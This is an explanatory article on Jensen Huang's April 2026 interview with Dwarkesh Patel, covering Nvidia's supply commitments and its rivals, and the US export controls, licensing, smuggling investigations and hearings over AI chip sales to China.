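# Jensen Huang and Dwarkesh Patel on AI chips, China and safety talks

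## The interview and the terms it uses

On April 15, 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an interview with Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, the American company that supplies most of the world's AI chips. They talked about Nvidia's suppliers, competitors and investments, then spent more than half an hour arguing over whether the United States should let Nvidia sell its chips to China. During the argument, Huang called for American and Chinese AI researchers to start talking to each other about what nobody should use AI for.

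Huang co-founded Nvidia and left after 33 years, as Lilly reported in *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang Resigns After 33 Years, As Interim CEO Steps In* (2026). The company began in computer graphics, and Huang says it was the only one of 60 firms in the field to survive. AI has since made it enormous. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $215.9 billion for the fiscal year that ended in January. In the last quarter, $62.3 billion of its $68.1 billion in revenue came from data centers.

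Patel started his podcast in 2020, while studying computer science at the University of Texas at Austin, and became known for long interviews with AI researchers and the heads of technology companies. He prepares heavily but is not a chip engineer. When Huang told him that the industry could clear any shortage of parts within two or three years, Patel replied that other guests had told him the opposite and that he lacked the technical knowledge to decide between them. Huang answered that Patel was talking to the expert.

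Nvidia announced on November 12, 2026 that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and board member, effective immediately. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer since 2013, is interim chief executive while the board looks for a permanent successor inside and outside the company.

### The five parts

The recording runs 1 hour, 43 minutes and 12 seconds, according to the listener's notes in *Jensen Huang × Dwarkesh Patel* (2026), though people often call it a two-hour interview. *Jensen Huang*, the transcript Patel published with the episode, divides the interview into five parts.

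| Starts at | Subject | Length (min:sec) |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00:00 | Whether Nvidia's biggest advantage is its grip on scarce supplies | 16:25 |
| 0:16:25 | Whether TPUs, Google's own AI chips, will break Nvidia's hold on the market | 24:41 |
| 0:41:06 | Why Nvidia does not become a hyperscaler, a company that rents out computing from giant data centers | 16:30 |
| 0:57:36 | Whether the United States should sell AI chips to China | 37:30 |
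| 1:35:06 | Why Nvidia does not develop several different kinds of chip at once | 8:06 |

The China part is much longer than the others, and it drew most of the attention afterwards. The first hour is more relevant to China than the headings suggest. If AI chips are very hard to make, China will struggle to replace the ones it cannot buy. And if Nvidia's customers can easily switch to other chips, Huang seems less likely to keep Chinese developers loyal to Nvidia, as he hopes to.

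### Patel as devil's advocate

Patel opened the China part of the interview by telling Huang that he did not know what he thought about selling chips to China, but that he liked to play devil's advocate against his guests.

Two months earlier, Patel had taken the other side and argued for trade. On February 13 (Fortune, 2026), he interviewed Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei supports export controls, the US rules that ban the sale of certain chips and chipmaking tools abroad or require a license for it. Patel asked why America and China could not each have a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", Amodei's phrase for a very large number of highly capable AI systems working at once. He said that America's decision to engage with China in the 1970s and 1980s had been right in retrospect, because more than a billion people became much wealthier, even though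 their government stayed authoritarian. He added that withholding chips gives up gains on both sides. Amodei replied that America could sell China the cures that AI discovers and still withhold the chips and data centers.

In April, Patel was trying out an argument on Huang that was close to the one Amodei had made to Patel in February. That does not make the argument weaker, but it would be a mistake to read it as Patel's settled opinion.

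Both of Patel's guests had a commercial interest in whether China could buy the chips. Huang's company, Nvidia, would make the sales, and Amodei's company, Anthropic, competes with the Chinese labs that would use the chips. Nvidia was also investing $10 billion in Anthropic, which had committed to take up to a gigawatt of computing capacity from Nvidia, according to The Star's *Nvidia's Huang says Mythos shows need for US-China AI dialogue* (2026), a Bloomberg report from the day after the interview.

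### The question between them

Huang and Patel disagree about what would happen in China without Nvidia's best chips. Washington had agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia ship an older chip, the H200. Patel argued that without the best chips, Chinese labs would have less computing power, reach dangerous capabilities later and run fewer copies of their models, which would give American companies time to prepare. Huang replied that China already has all the computing power it needs to build and run such models, so the controls mostly hand the world's second-largest computing market to Chinese chipmakers. Patel gave the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had announced a few days earlier and was keeping from general release because of its skill at finding software flaws. He asked whether millions of copies of a similar Chinese model would threaten American security. Huang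 said that Mythos had needed only a "fairly mundane" amount of computing, which China has in abundance. In his view, withholding chips therefore cannot prevent a Chinese Mythos, and safety requires other measures. He proposed that researchers in the two countries talk, and that both sides try to "agree on what not to use the AI for". He returned to this idea when Patel later asked why computing power that can run such a model is not a weapon, and The Star put it in its headline.

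### From a design to a data center

Much of this dispute is about quantities. *Compute* is the processing power used to build and run AI models. Engineers usually measure it in flops (floating-point operations per second), where an operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A company's or country's compute is roughly the number of chips it has times the speed of each. A buyer whose chips are half as fast can therefore catch up by using twice as many, if somebody can manufacture them, connect them and supply the electricity. Huang thought China could do all three, but Patel doubted that it could manufacture enough chips.

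An *AI chip*, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic in AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor (a CPU) is good at doing many different things in sequence. Nvidia's chips, called GPUs after their origin in graphics, do thousands of similar small calculations side by side, and Huang put the gain at 100 to 200 times for tasks that suit them. Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, came before Blackwell, and at the time of the interview Nvidia planned to release the next generation, Vera Rubin, later in 2026. Other AI chips include Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium, and the Ascend, made by the Chinese electronics company Huawei.

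Nvidia designs its chips, and other companies manufacture them. Patel went through the steps in his first question. Nvidia sends a design file to TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. TSMC makes the processors and packages them with memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. Another manufacturer in Taiwan then assembles the packages into racks, the tall cabinets that stand in rows in a data center. A large data center has thousands of them. One rack, the GB200 NVL72, holds 72 Blackwell GPUs and 36 CPUs, needs liquid cooling and draws 120 kilowatts, according to *Jensen Huang × Dwarkesh Patel*. That is about as much power as 100 average American homes use.

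China finds two of these steps especially hard to copy: making the processors and making the memory.

A *process node* is a generation of chip manufacturing. The industry labels nodes in nanometers, and newer nodes have smaller numbers, so 5nm came after 7nm and 3nm came after 5nm. The number once described the size of a feature on the chip but is now only a name. A newer node fits more transistors into the same area and uses less electricity per operation. Patel described Nvidia as the biggest customer for TSMC's 3nm node and Chinese factories as stuck at 7nm. Huang accepted that they make 7nm chips, which he called good enough, and predicted that they would move on to newer nodes.

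Patel thought they were stuck because they lacked machines for *EUV* (extreme ultraviolet lithography). Chip factories print circuits with light, and finer patterns require light of a shorter wavelength. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines, and export controls keep them out of China. A factory can get to 7nm with older machines by printing the same layer several times, but this takes longer and tends to ruin more chips.

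The memory is *HBM*, high-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory chips right beside the processor, designed to deliver data fast enough to keep the processor busy. A rough calculation shows why this matters. An AI model is a very long list of numbers, its parameters, and it writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters of one byte each, and the chip must read all of them for every token. That is 100 gigabytes per token. The H200 can read 4.8 terabytes per second, a figure also from *Jensen Huang × Dwarkesh Patel*, so it can read the whole model at most 48 times a second, which limits a single user to 48 tokens a second. With half the bandwidth the limit falls to 24, however quickly the chip can multiply. Operators partly get around this by serving many users with each reading, but the limit remains. Patel argued that China's older memory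 would hold it back badly for this reason, and that the most advanced HBM also requires EUV. Huang rejected the second point outright and answered the first by saying again that China could connect more chips.

### Training, inference and software

Developers need this hardware for two jobs. *Training* builds a model: a computer goes through a huge body of data and adjusts the model's parameters little by little until it performs well. *Inference* is running the finished model, which takes computing power every time someone uses it. In his question about Mythos, Patel asked first about the chips to train such a model and then about the chips to run millions of copies. A country might have enough compute to train one dangerous model but not enough to run it on a large scale, and Patel thought that a million copies of an AI hacker would be far more dangerous than a thousand.

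Programmers write software for Nvidia's chips using *CUDA*, a platform that Huang said the company had supported for 20 years, losing money on it for most of that time. In its annual report for fiscal 2026, Nvidia describes CUDA as the foundation that runs on all of its GPUs, with hundreds of specialized software libraries and tools on top. Programmers have to adapt CUDA code before it can run on a Huawei or Google chip. One of the two men's main disagreements is about how much work that takes. Huang said it takes a lot, while Patel pointed out that Anthropic already runs its models on Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's chips.

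Huang uses "American tech stack" to mean American chips together with the software, models and applications that people build on them. He compares the AI industry to a cake with five layers, which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang ‘nearly lost his composure’* lists as energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. He complains that export controls make companies in the chip layer give up a whole market for the benefit of the model layer, and of one company in particular, evidently Anthropic.

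The last term is *open-weight model*, a model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. Both men say "open source", which strictly requires more, such as the training code. China's DeepSeek and Kimi models are open-weight. Anthropic's Claude is closed, and customers can use it only through servers that Anthropic or its partners control. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (2026) that Huang was still telling Washington in July 2026 to embrace models like Kimi rather than ban them.

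Huang had a commercial reason to care which chips such models run on. Nvidia warned investors in the same annual report that open-source AI could reduce demand for its products if developers deploy it on competitors' platforms. Anyone who downloads a free model that works best on Huawei's chips has a reason to buy from Huawei. Huang told Patel that if DeepSeek ever came out on Huawei first, it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation".

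## What Nvidia may sell to China and what it has sold

On the day of the interview, Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip one generation older than its best, with a US government license. Very few had reached China, largely because the Chinese government was turning them away. Huang and Patel argued mostly about American policy, but Chinese policy affected H200 sales at least as much.

### The first limits and the chips made to fit them

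The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first broad American controls on AI chips on October 7, 2022, and gave mostly military reasons for them. According to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and track its own citizens. The bureau already had controls on military uses, but it thought they were losing their effect because China deliberately mixes civilian and military industry and exporters often cannot tell what a product is for. The new rule restricted chips by their performance, for every buyer in China.

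A chip needed a license if it reached two limits at once. The first was exchanging data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. The second was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip can do per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second reaches that score, as does one that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations. Multiplying by the bits stops a manufacturer from changing a chip's score just by advertising its speed at a different precision. Officials would review most applications under a "presumption of denial", which means that they refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to.

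The export rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so a manufacturer could keep the calculating speed and slow down the links. Nvidia did this with the A800 and H800, which it made for Chinese customers. Slower links are a nuisance in training, where thousands of chips constantly exchange results, but each chip still calculates as fast as before.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap from November 17, 2023. It dropped the limit on links and kept the calculation score, now called total processing performance. It also added performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Density identifies small chips that are weak individually but powerful when combined. Anything that scored 4,800 or more still needed a license. According to Export Compliance Daily, the rule also covered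 chips that scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, and chips that scored at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

A chip that does 145 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 2,320, just under 2,400, so only the last threshold matters. To stay below it, the chip needs a density under 3.2, which means an area of more than 725 square millimeters. A big, fairly slow chip could still go to China. Nvidia designed the H20 to meet the limits, as Becher explains in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. None of these thresholds covered memory speed, so a chip could calculate slowly enough to pass and still be useful for inference, which depends heavily on memory bandwidth.

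Under the 2023 rule, a company headquartered in China also needed a license for advanced chips even if it wanted to install them abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security worried that Chinese firms would otherwise set up servers in other countries and train their models there. The rule did not require a license for renting time on chips that somebody else owned.

In a comment on the first rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would fill the gap left by American companies, which is a version of Huang's main argument. The bureau replied that it shared the concern about controls that put American companies at a disadvantage and wanted the controls to be as focused as possible, but it still expanded them.

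### From the H20 to the H200

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. In April, the Trump administration tightened the rules for China by stopping Nvidia from shipping even the H20. It announced in May that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and in July it reversed its decision on the H20.

On December 8, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and that its American rival AMD could sell the similar MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to JD Supra. This was a much bigger concession than allowing H20 sales, because Nvidia had not slowed the H200 down for the Chinese market.

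The government collects the fee as a tariff, though people often describe it as a share of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia had to route the chips from Taiwan through the United States so that the government could charge the 25%, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the tariff and the new licensing policy used the same performance thresholds.

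That policy took effect on January 15, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and read memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The 21,000 limit is more than four times the score that required a license in 2022. The H200 reads memory at 4,800 gigabytes per second, well under the 6,500 limit.

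Several conditions came with this. Nvidia had to show that exports to China would not delay any American customer's order or take up factory capacity needed for American chips. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test samples from each shipment. The Chinese buyer had to screen its own customers, and Nvidia had to list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. Total shipments of a chip to China could not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers in the United States, so a chip that had sold well at home could still go to China in very large numbers, at least on paper.

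In the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the rule, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". This is close to Huang's argument about the American tech stack, so he had apparently persuaded the administration on older chips by April.

### What was legal on April 15, 2026

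The January rule governed sales when Huang and Patel spoke, together with the parts of the 2023 rule that it left in place.

| Transaction | US rule on the day of the interview |
|---|---|
| Exporting an H200, or a weaker chip that also needed a license, from the United States to a user in China | License required, decided case by case |
| Shipping the same chips to China from a third country | License required, normally refused |
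| Selling China a chip above the January ceilings, such as Nvidia's Blackwell chips | License required, normally refused |
| Selling advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company outside China | License required, normally refused |
| Renting out Nvidia chips in a non-Chinese company's data center abroad to a Chinese customer | No general license requirement |

When Patel argued against selling China Nvidia's best chips, he was defending the existing rule, which Huang wanted to loosen further. The United States had already settled on a policy between selling and not selling, though both men sometimes talked as if those were the only choices.

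The last row of the table is the least certain. When the government later restricted this kind of renting, it also made claims about the legal status of earlier deals, but the law firm Morrison Foerster considers those claims contestable.

### Licensed but not delivered

The Chinese government had its own policy. On January 13, when the new rule was posted, Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had said China was "rejecting" the H200 and outfoxing the American strategy.

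Six months later, on July 14, Kessler told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). More companies were getting permission to buy, but Li (2026) called deliveries negligible in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*.

Slow American paperwork is probably not the main reason for this. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people with knowledge of the matter said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

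The first real deliveries came in August, when China let in a limited number of H200s for TikTok's owner ByteDance and the internet company Tencent, deciding on each import separately, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. The American licenses were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside the Chinese mainland.

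The two governments' conditions were hard to meet together. China wanted most of the chips kept off the mainland. The United States reviewed applications case by case only for users in China or Macau, and normally refused Chinese companies anywhere else. Putting the chips in Hong Kong may have been one way to satisfy both governments, since it is outside the mainland but American export rules count it as part of China.

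Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third fiscal quarter, roughly August to October, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg report. That is much more than "minimal" but small for Nvidia, which took in $68.1 billion in the quarter that ended in January.

Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better hardware from Nvidia. If he is right, Nvidia could not have regained its Chinese market through American permission alone. That would weaken Huang's claim to Patel that the controls were handing this market to Chinese chipmakers. Huang could answer that Beijing had learned from years of American restrictions not to depend on Nvidia. The delivery figures fit both explanations,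 because they show that Beijing was holding back purchases in 2026 but not when or why it decided to.

The January rule would have permitted large numbers of American chips to enter China, but they did not arrive in the first half of the year. This also undercuts anyone who blamed the rule for a surge in that period.

### The reversal in November

American policy got stricter again after the interview, in two steps. The first was small. Exporters had asked whether Chinese-owned companies outside China still needed licenses after the administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. On May 31, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that they did. The guidance did not require legitimate data center operators to stop using the chips they already had.

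The second step, a rule the bureau released in mid-November, was much bigger. It blocked most of the renting that the 2023 rule had not covered, and took effect on November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two main changes for chip sales.

First, anyone who exports or passes on advanced chips now needs a license if they know that the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The rule applies worldwide. The threshold is a combined score of 12 million, on the same scale as before. About 570 chips at the January ceiling of 21,000 would reach it. Blackwell chips are above that ceiling, so fewer than eight of the 72-chip racks described earlier would be enough. A Chinese lab can still rent a modest cluster, but not one of the size that companies use to train leading models.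 Operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the chips among linked data centers that share their work, because the rule counts those data centers together.

Second, exporters now need licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the government thinks chips in these countries may end up in China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. Data centers that were already serving Chinese customers on a significant scale have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

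The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that the rule was meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. This makes sense because a lab in Beijing can train a model on chips in Malaysia about as well as on chips next door. For the same reason, physical deliveries were a poor guide to how much Nvidia hardware Chinese labs were using before November. Technopolis News reported that every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of training on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia may not sell to China, but it did not explain what the signs were. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, told the outlet that the training may have taken place in data centers outside China.

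On November 17, two days before the rule took effect, Nvidia gave up on selling the H200 in China. Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping Hopper chips there and had left them out of its forecasts. Harvey Jones, the new board chair, explained that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", Deccan Chronicle reported. Nvidia also set up a board committee to oversee export controls.

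The new rule might hurt Nvidia more than the loss of $2.4 billion a quarter. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could cut the company's data-center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. Kress disagreed, saying that other customers were waiting for newer chips such as Vera Rubin and would make up for the lost sales. If she is right, refusing Chinese-linked buyers costs Nvidia little as long as it can sell everything it makes.

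### Smuggling and the hearings in Congress

Smugglers have also brought Nvidia chips into China. Nvidia usually sells its chips to companies that build them into servers. Those companies sell the servers to data centers and cloud providers, which may resell them or rent them out. Huang told senators in December that he thought the smuggling was happening after the chips had left Nvidia's direct customers. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

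The same chain of sales makes it hard to estimate how many chips reach China this way. Technopolis News reported that some critics of Nvidia think as much as 20% of its revenue comes from China-linked demand, but that would include legal rentals and licensed sales as well as smuggling. The $104 billion in revenue that Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary reported for 2025 doesn't show how many chips reached China either, because chips may not end up where a company books the sale.

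Much of the investigation concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought chips from Nvidia. Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June. A spokesperson said Nvidia stopped voluntarily, since the government had neither blacklisted Megaspeed nor sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter, the formal notice that a company needs a license to ship to a particular customer. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, points out that the government's failure to do either helps Nvidia's defense and hurts Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, has also blamed Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner. When the bureau announced the November rule, it said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, although the bureau is part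 of Lutnick's department.

Nvidia reinstated Huang as chief executive after a brief absence, and he has since testified twice. On December 1, members of two House committees questioned him for 11 hours behind closed doors. In his prepared statement, he said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said that by the end of the day Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted there, which he had previously denied. The committee's Republican majority reported that he did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or why it had stopped.

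Two days later Huang testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee. Tim Scott, its Republican chairman, cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). All three countries are on the list in the November rule. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, said Huang had "spent years boosting the profits of his company" at the expense of national security, and asked why the government had let him.

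Huang said that Nvidia had followed the law and had not sold restricted chips to anyone it believed would divert them. When Andy Kim, a Democratic senator, asked about companies that rent out Nvidia's chips, Huang replied that those companies' users were not his customers and that it was hard to know who the users were. He also described Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia developed to check the identity and location of its chips after selling them. It could make smuggling much harder, but Huang acknowledged that some customers and countries might not accept it.

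Technopolis News linked Huang's November resignation in part to his relationship with a Megaspeed executive. Mollman and Feldman write that US intelligence officials reportedly suspect the executive of ties to Chinese intelligence. A Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

Huang held to much of what he had told Patel about the policy. Katie Britt, a Republican senator, asked why he supported selling chips to a country that he agreed was a threat. He answered that older generations of American technology should be able to compete abroad if the government permits it. Britt called this "totally unacceptable". The committee has asked Lutnick to appear on December 17 and has authorized a subpoena in case he refuses.

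## Nvidia's hold on chip supply and its rivals

Patel began by asking Huang whether Nvidia could lose its position. Other companies make Nvidia's chips, so a rival with a good design could in principle go to the same manufacturers. Patel wondered whether the real obstacle was that Nvidia had already bought up the parts. A shortage of parts would also matter for sales to China, because a chip sold to a Chinese lab might be one that an American lab was waiting for.

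### Buying parts years ahead

Patel pointed to Nvidia's purchase commitments, its promises to buy parts and factory capacity. The company's latest filings showed almost $100 billion of them, and SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, had reported that they would reach $250 billion. They covered processors, memory and packaging. A competitor might design an excellent chip and then find that nobody had the capacity to make it or the memory to go with it.

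Huang agreed that few others could do this, but he thought the signed contracts were only part of the reason. Suppliers also expand without contracts because he has explained to their chief executives how big the AI industry will get. Their main risk is building a factory and having no buyers. Nvidia has so many customers that suppliers trust it to buy their parts and sell what it makes from them. More parts let Nvidia sell more systems, so it can promise suppliers larger purchases next time. A small chip designer has trouble starting this cycle because it has no sales to show suppliers. Huang had already told suppliers in November 2025 that they could "take it to the bank", meaning Nvidia's balance sheet, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Rejects ‘AI Bubble’ After Record Q3 Results*.

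Huang gave the example of Micron, the American memory maker. He said he had laid out his predictions to its chief executive years earlier, and that Micron had invested heavily in high-bandwidth memory as a result. Other suppliers took longer to believe him.

The commitments soon passed the figure Patel had quoted. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* reports that they rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in late July, mostly because Nvidia was buying memory. Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that they had reached $390 billion by November. Schilling's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* gives the same figure for supply alone. Nvidia's commitments to customers brought the total to $540 billion.

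Of the $279 billion Nvidia had promised to pay as of July, $92 billion was due in the rest of the fiscal year ending in January 2027, $87 billion in the next year, $88 billion in the year after that, and only $12 billion in all later years. The products Nvidia sold in the July quarter cost it $24.1 billion to make. At that rate, $279 billion would pay for almost three years of production, though Nvidia is growing so fast that it will get through it sooner.

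Part of the increase probably reflects higher prices rather than more parts. Nvidia blamed expensive memory for slow consumer PC sales in the same quarter, and Shilov reported that rising costs had led the company to revise its prices for the fiscal year that starts in January 2027. The commitments are also a risk for Nvidia, because it would still owe suppliers the money if customers stopped buying.

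Huang said he had done all this in person, by talking to other chief executives, so his resignation in November tested how much depended on him. Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that Kress told analysts customers and suppliers were "100% behind us" and that the supply agreements ran to the end of the decade. Kerravala thinks the systems, software and supply chain around Nvidia's chips had always protected it, rather than the chips themselves, and that this arrangement was holding up so far. But one week is too short to test this well, and most of the contracts were signed before then.

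### Whether shortages end in two or three years

Huang told Patel that no bottleneck lasts longer than two or three years. He said the whole industry "swarms" any part that runs short. His example was CoWoS, TSMC's method of packaging processors with memory. The CoWoS shortage was widely discussed until TSMC doubled its capacity several times, and Huang said people now seldom mention it. He was more worried about electricians, plumbers and energy policy.

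Patel thought some parts would be much harder to scale than packaging. He quoted SemiAnalysis figures that put AI chips at 60% of the output of N3, TSMC's 3nm node, in 2026 and 86% in 2027. AI companies have grown partly by taking capacity from phones and other products, and Patel argued that they would soon run out of products to displace.

Suppose TSMC makes 100 wafers (the silicon discs that it cuts into chips) on this node in 2026, and 60 of them are for AI. Doubling the AI wafers to 120 in 2027, when AI has 86% of the total, would require about 140 wafers overall, or 40% more. Doubling them to 240 the year after would require 72% more wafers overall, even if every other product got none. TSMC could move some of this work to its newer 2nm node, and each wafer can do more computing as designs improve. Huang relied on the second point, saying Nvidia was improving efficiency by 10 or 20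 times while it added capacity.

Patel said that both processors and memory depend on ASML's EUV machines and asked how the industry could double the number of machines every year. Huang replied that nothing about this was hard to scale. "Once you can build one, you can build ten," he said, and once you can build ten you can build a million. He said he would not have to persuade ASML himself, because if he convinced TSMC, ASML would be convinced too.

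This seems too quick, because each company along the chain from Nvidia to TSMC, ASML and ASML's own suppliers can wait until it feels sure of the demand. Huang had just said that even some memory makers, which deal with Nvidia directly, were slow to believe him. The blogger Zvi, an Nvidia shareholder, raises a simpler objection in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. He notes that Huang says he can expand his supply chain as much as he likes with a few years' notice, but keeps failing to expand it enough.

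Some newer agreements do fit Huang's timetable. Kinsus, a Taiwanese company, makes substrates, the layered boards on which finished chips sit. In November 2026 Nvidia announced that Kinsus would expand the substrate capacity it dedicates to Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level by the third quarter of 2028, less than two years later. But a substrate plant does not need EUV machines, so this is weak evidence about the part of the supply chain that worried Patel.

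Patel was closer to right about whether supply would slow Nvidia down. A month before their interview, Huang said in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026) that power and chip supply were both near their limits and "you couldn't double anything, really." Nvidia's revenue in the July and October quarters was in fact more than double that of a year earlier. But Huang forecast growth of only 70% for the following fiscal year, and he gave supply as the reason. He told analysts in August that demand was "much greater" than that and "everybody is really running flat out", according to Fortune (2026). Nvidia raised the forecast to about 75% in November.

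Huang could still be right that each shortage ends within three years, but buyers would keep waiting for chips if a different part ran short each year. Packaging was short, then memory was, and something else may be next.

### CUDA, clouds and customers who write their own software

In Huang's account, half of Nvidia's advantage is parts and the other half is software. Patel doubted that the software mattered much to the customers who spend the most.

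Patel first argued that a GPU's flexibility looks wasted on AI, which mostly repeats the same multiplication. AI researchers had told him that a TPU is one large grid of circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, while a GPU gives up some of its area to circuits for managing different tasks. He also noted that two of the world's top three models, Claude and Gemini, had been trained on Google's TPUs.

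Huang answered that AI involves more than multiplication, and that researchers need a programmable chip to run the new kinds of model they keep inventing. He thought most progress comes from such inventions, since transistors improve by only about 25% a year, and he credited the inventions with much of the gain from Hopper to Blackwell. One of his examples was the mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Zvi points out that Google invented these models on TPUs, which makes the example an awkward one.

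Patel's second argument was that Nvidia's largest customers are big enough to write their own kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a chip. He said about 60% of Nvidia's revenue came from five hyperscalers. OpenAI uses Nvidia's chips but writes kernels in Triton, a language that also works on other companies' chips. AI models are also getting better at writing kernels, because a computer can easily check whether a new kernel is correct and runs faster. If AI can soon write a good kernel for any chip, CUDA will give Nvidia much less protection from rivals.

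Huang gave several replies:

- Developers trust CUDA. When a program fails, they can assume that the mistake is in their own code and not in the mountain of code underneath.
- There are several hundred million Nvidia GPUs in use, so software written for them will run almost anywhere.
- Every large cloud company offers Nvidia chips, so a startup can choose CUDA before it has chosen a cloud.
- Nvidia's engineers work inside the AI labs, where they often make a customer's software two or three times faster.
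- The hyperscalers buy most of their Nvidia chips to rent out, and the companies renting them want Nvidia.

Later shipments support the argument about clouds. Nvidia began shipping Vera Rubin racks later in 2026 to CoreWeave, Microsoft, Oracle, Nebius and Google (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). Google sells its own chips but still needs Nvidia's for its cloud customers.

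The last reply is harder to judge. Patel objected that the companies renting all this computing are mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and a few other large labs, which can afford to make other chips work. Huang said the premise was wrong and pointed to tens of thousands of AI companies. For the July quarter, Nvidia reported $89.0 billion in data-center revenue, of which $48.7 billion, about 55%, came from hyperscalers. Sales to smaller clouds, industry and other businesses were growing faster. But the smaller clouds also rent to hyperscalers, so it isn't clear from the accounts who finally uses the chips.

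Huang also said that no platform did more work for its total cost than Nvidia's, and complained that Google and Amazon would not submit their chips to InferenceMAX, a public test of the cost of running models. He said he would "love" to see Amazon demonstrate the 40% advantage it claims for Trainium. His argument is less persuasive because customers can also compare chips privately. Anthropic runs its models on all three companies' hardware and can measure the costs for itself.

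Zvi thinks Nvidia's advantages are real but that Huang oversold them. He argues that Google could close most of the software gap by publishing its internal kernel libraries for TPUs. Google prefers to keep them private and use its chips to win at AI, and Zvi thinks this choice is Nvidia's best protection from Google.

### Anthropic and the investment that Huang missed

A few days before the interview, Anthropic announced a deal with Google and the chip company Broadcom for several gigawatts of TPU capacity, more than it had committed to take from Nvidia. Patel asked why Anthropic would make this deal if Nvidia's chips were the cheapest to run.

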